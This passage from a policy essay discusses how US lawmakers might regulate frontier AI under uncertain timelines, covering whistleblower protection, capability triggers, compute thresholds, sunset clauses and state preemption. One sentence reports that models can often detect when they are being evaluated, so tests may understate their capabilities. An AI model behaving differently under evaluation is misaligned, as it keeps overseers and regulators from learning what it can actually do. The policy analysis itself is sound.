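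Legal protection would change the evidence legislators hear. At present an employee who wants attention may have to resign, as Jacob Coxon did. A protected employee could stay and bring documents, and a committee would learn more from those than from a resignation.

### Triggers tied to measured capability

A legislator can vote for a rule triggered by a model's capabilities without first deciding when a model will have them. For example, if independent testers find that a model can take over a well-defended network on its own, a law could bar its developer from releasing it until the testers have also tested its safeguards. That restriction would first apply within about a year if Amodei is right and never if Trump is right, in which case the rule would have cost little more than the tests.

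Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each policy to the event that makes it necessary. Security rules should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement if governments have already built the means to deliver it.

They warn against automatic triggers, however. AI has passed one supposedly decisive test after another without much change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant. That disagreement is also a reason to decide on a response beforehand, while nobody knows whom it will hurt. A sensible compromise would be a trigger that forces a public hearing and a vote within a month. Legislators could then ignore a misleading test result, but they would have to do so openly.

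Developers may also try to stay below a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues note that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a test may understate what they can do. Existing laws therefore rely mostly on size, which is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the FRONTIER Act would start at 10²⁶. Saxena says the FRONTIER Act's duties depend on what a system can do, but according to the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the Act's tiers depend on the size of the developer. Size is a poor measure of danger, since better methods may let a small company build a dangerous model cheaply. A law can use size to decide whose models must be tested, and then use the results to decide what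 happens next.

### Expiry dates and state laws

An expiry date makes legislators revisit a forecast once they can compare it with events. The June draft would have ended its audit and transparency duties after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By then legislators would know whether a forecast for 2027 or 2028 had come true.

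Expiry favours whoever wants the rule to end, because that party only has to block a renewal vote. If the predicted development arrives a year later than forecast, the rule could also lapse just before it is needed. A legislator who worries about this can make the rule continue by default and require a vote on whether to repeal it. For a moratorium, where a mistake costs $200 billion, she might prefer automatic expiry.

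The June draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, again for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates rejected it within hours. CCIA wants a single national rulebook, which would spare its members the cost of following many laws. But it would also make the whole country depend on one forecast. If Congress expected slow progress and was wrong, no state could act sooner.

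Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The rewritten bill would let California or New York act on a shorter AI timeline than Congress does, but it would also result in the patchwork that CCIA complains about, and somebody would have to judge which state laws count as stricter.
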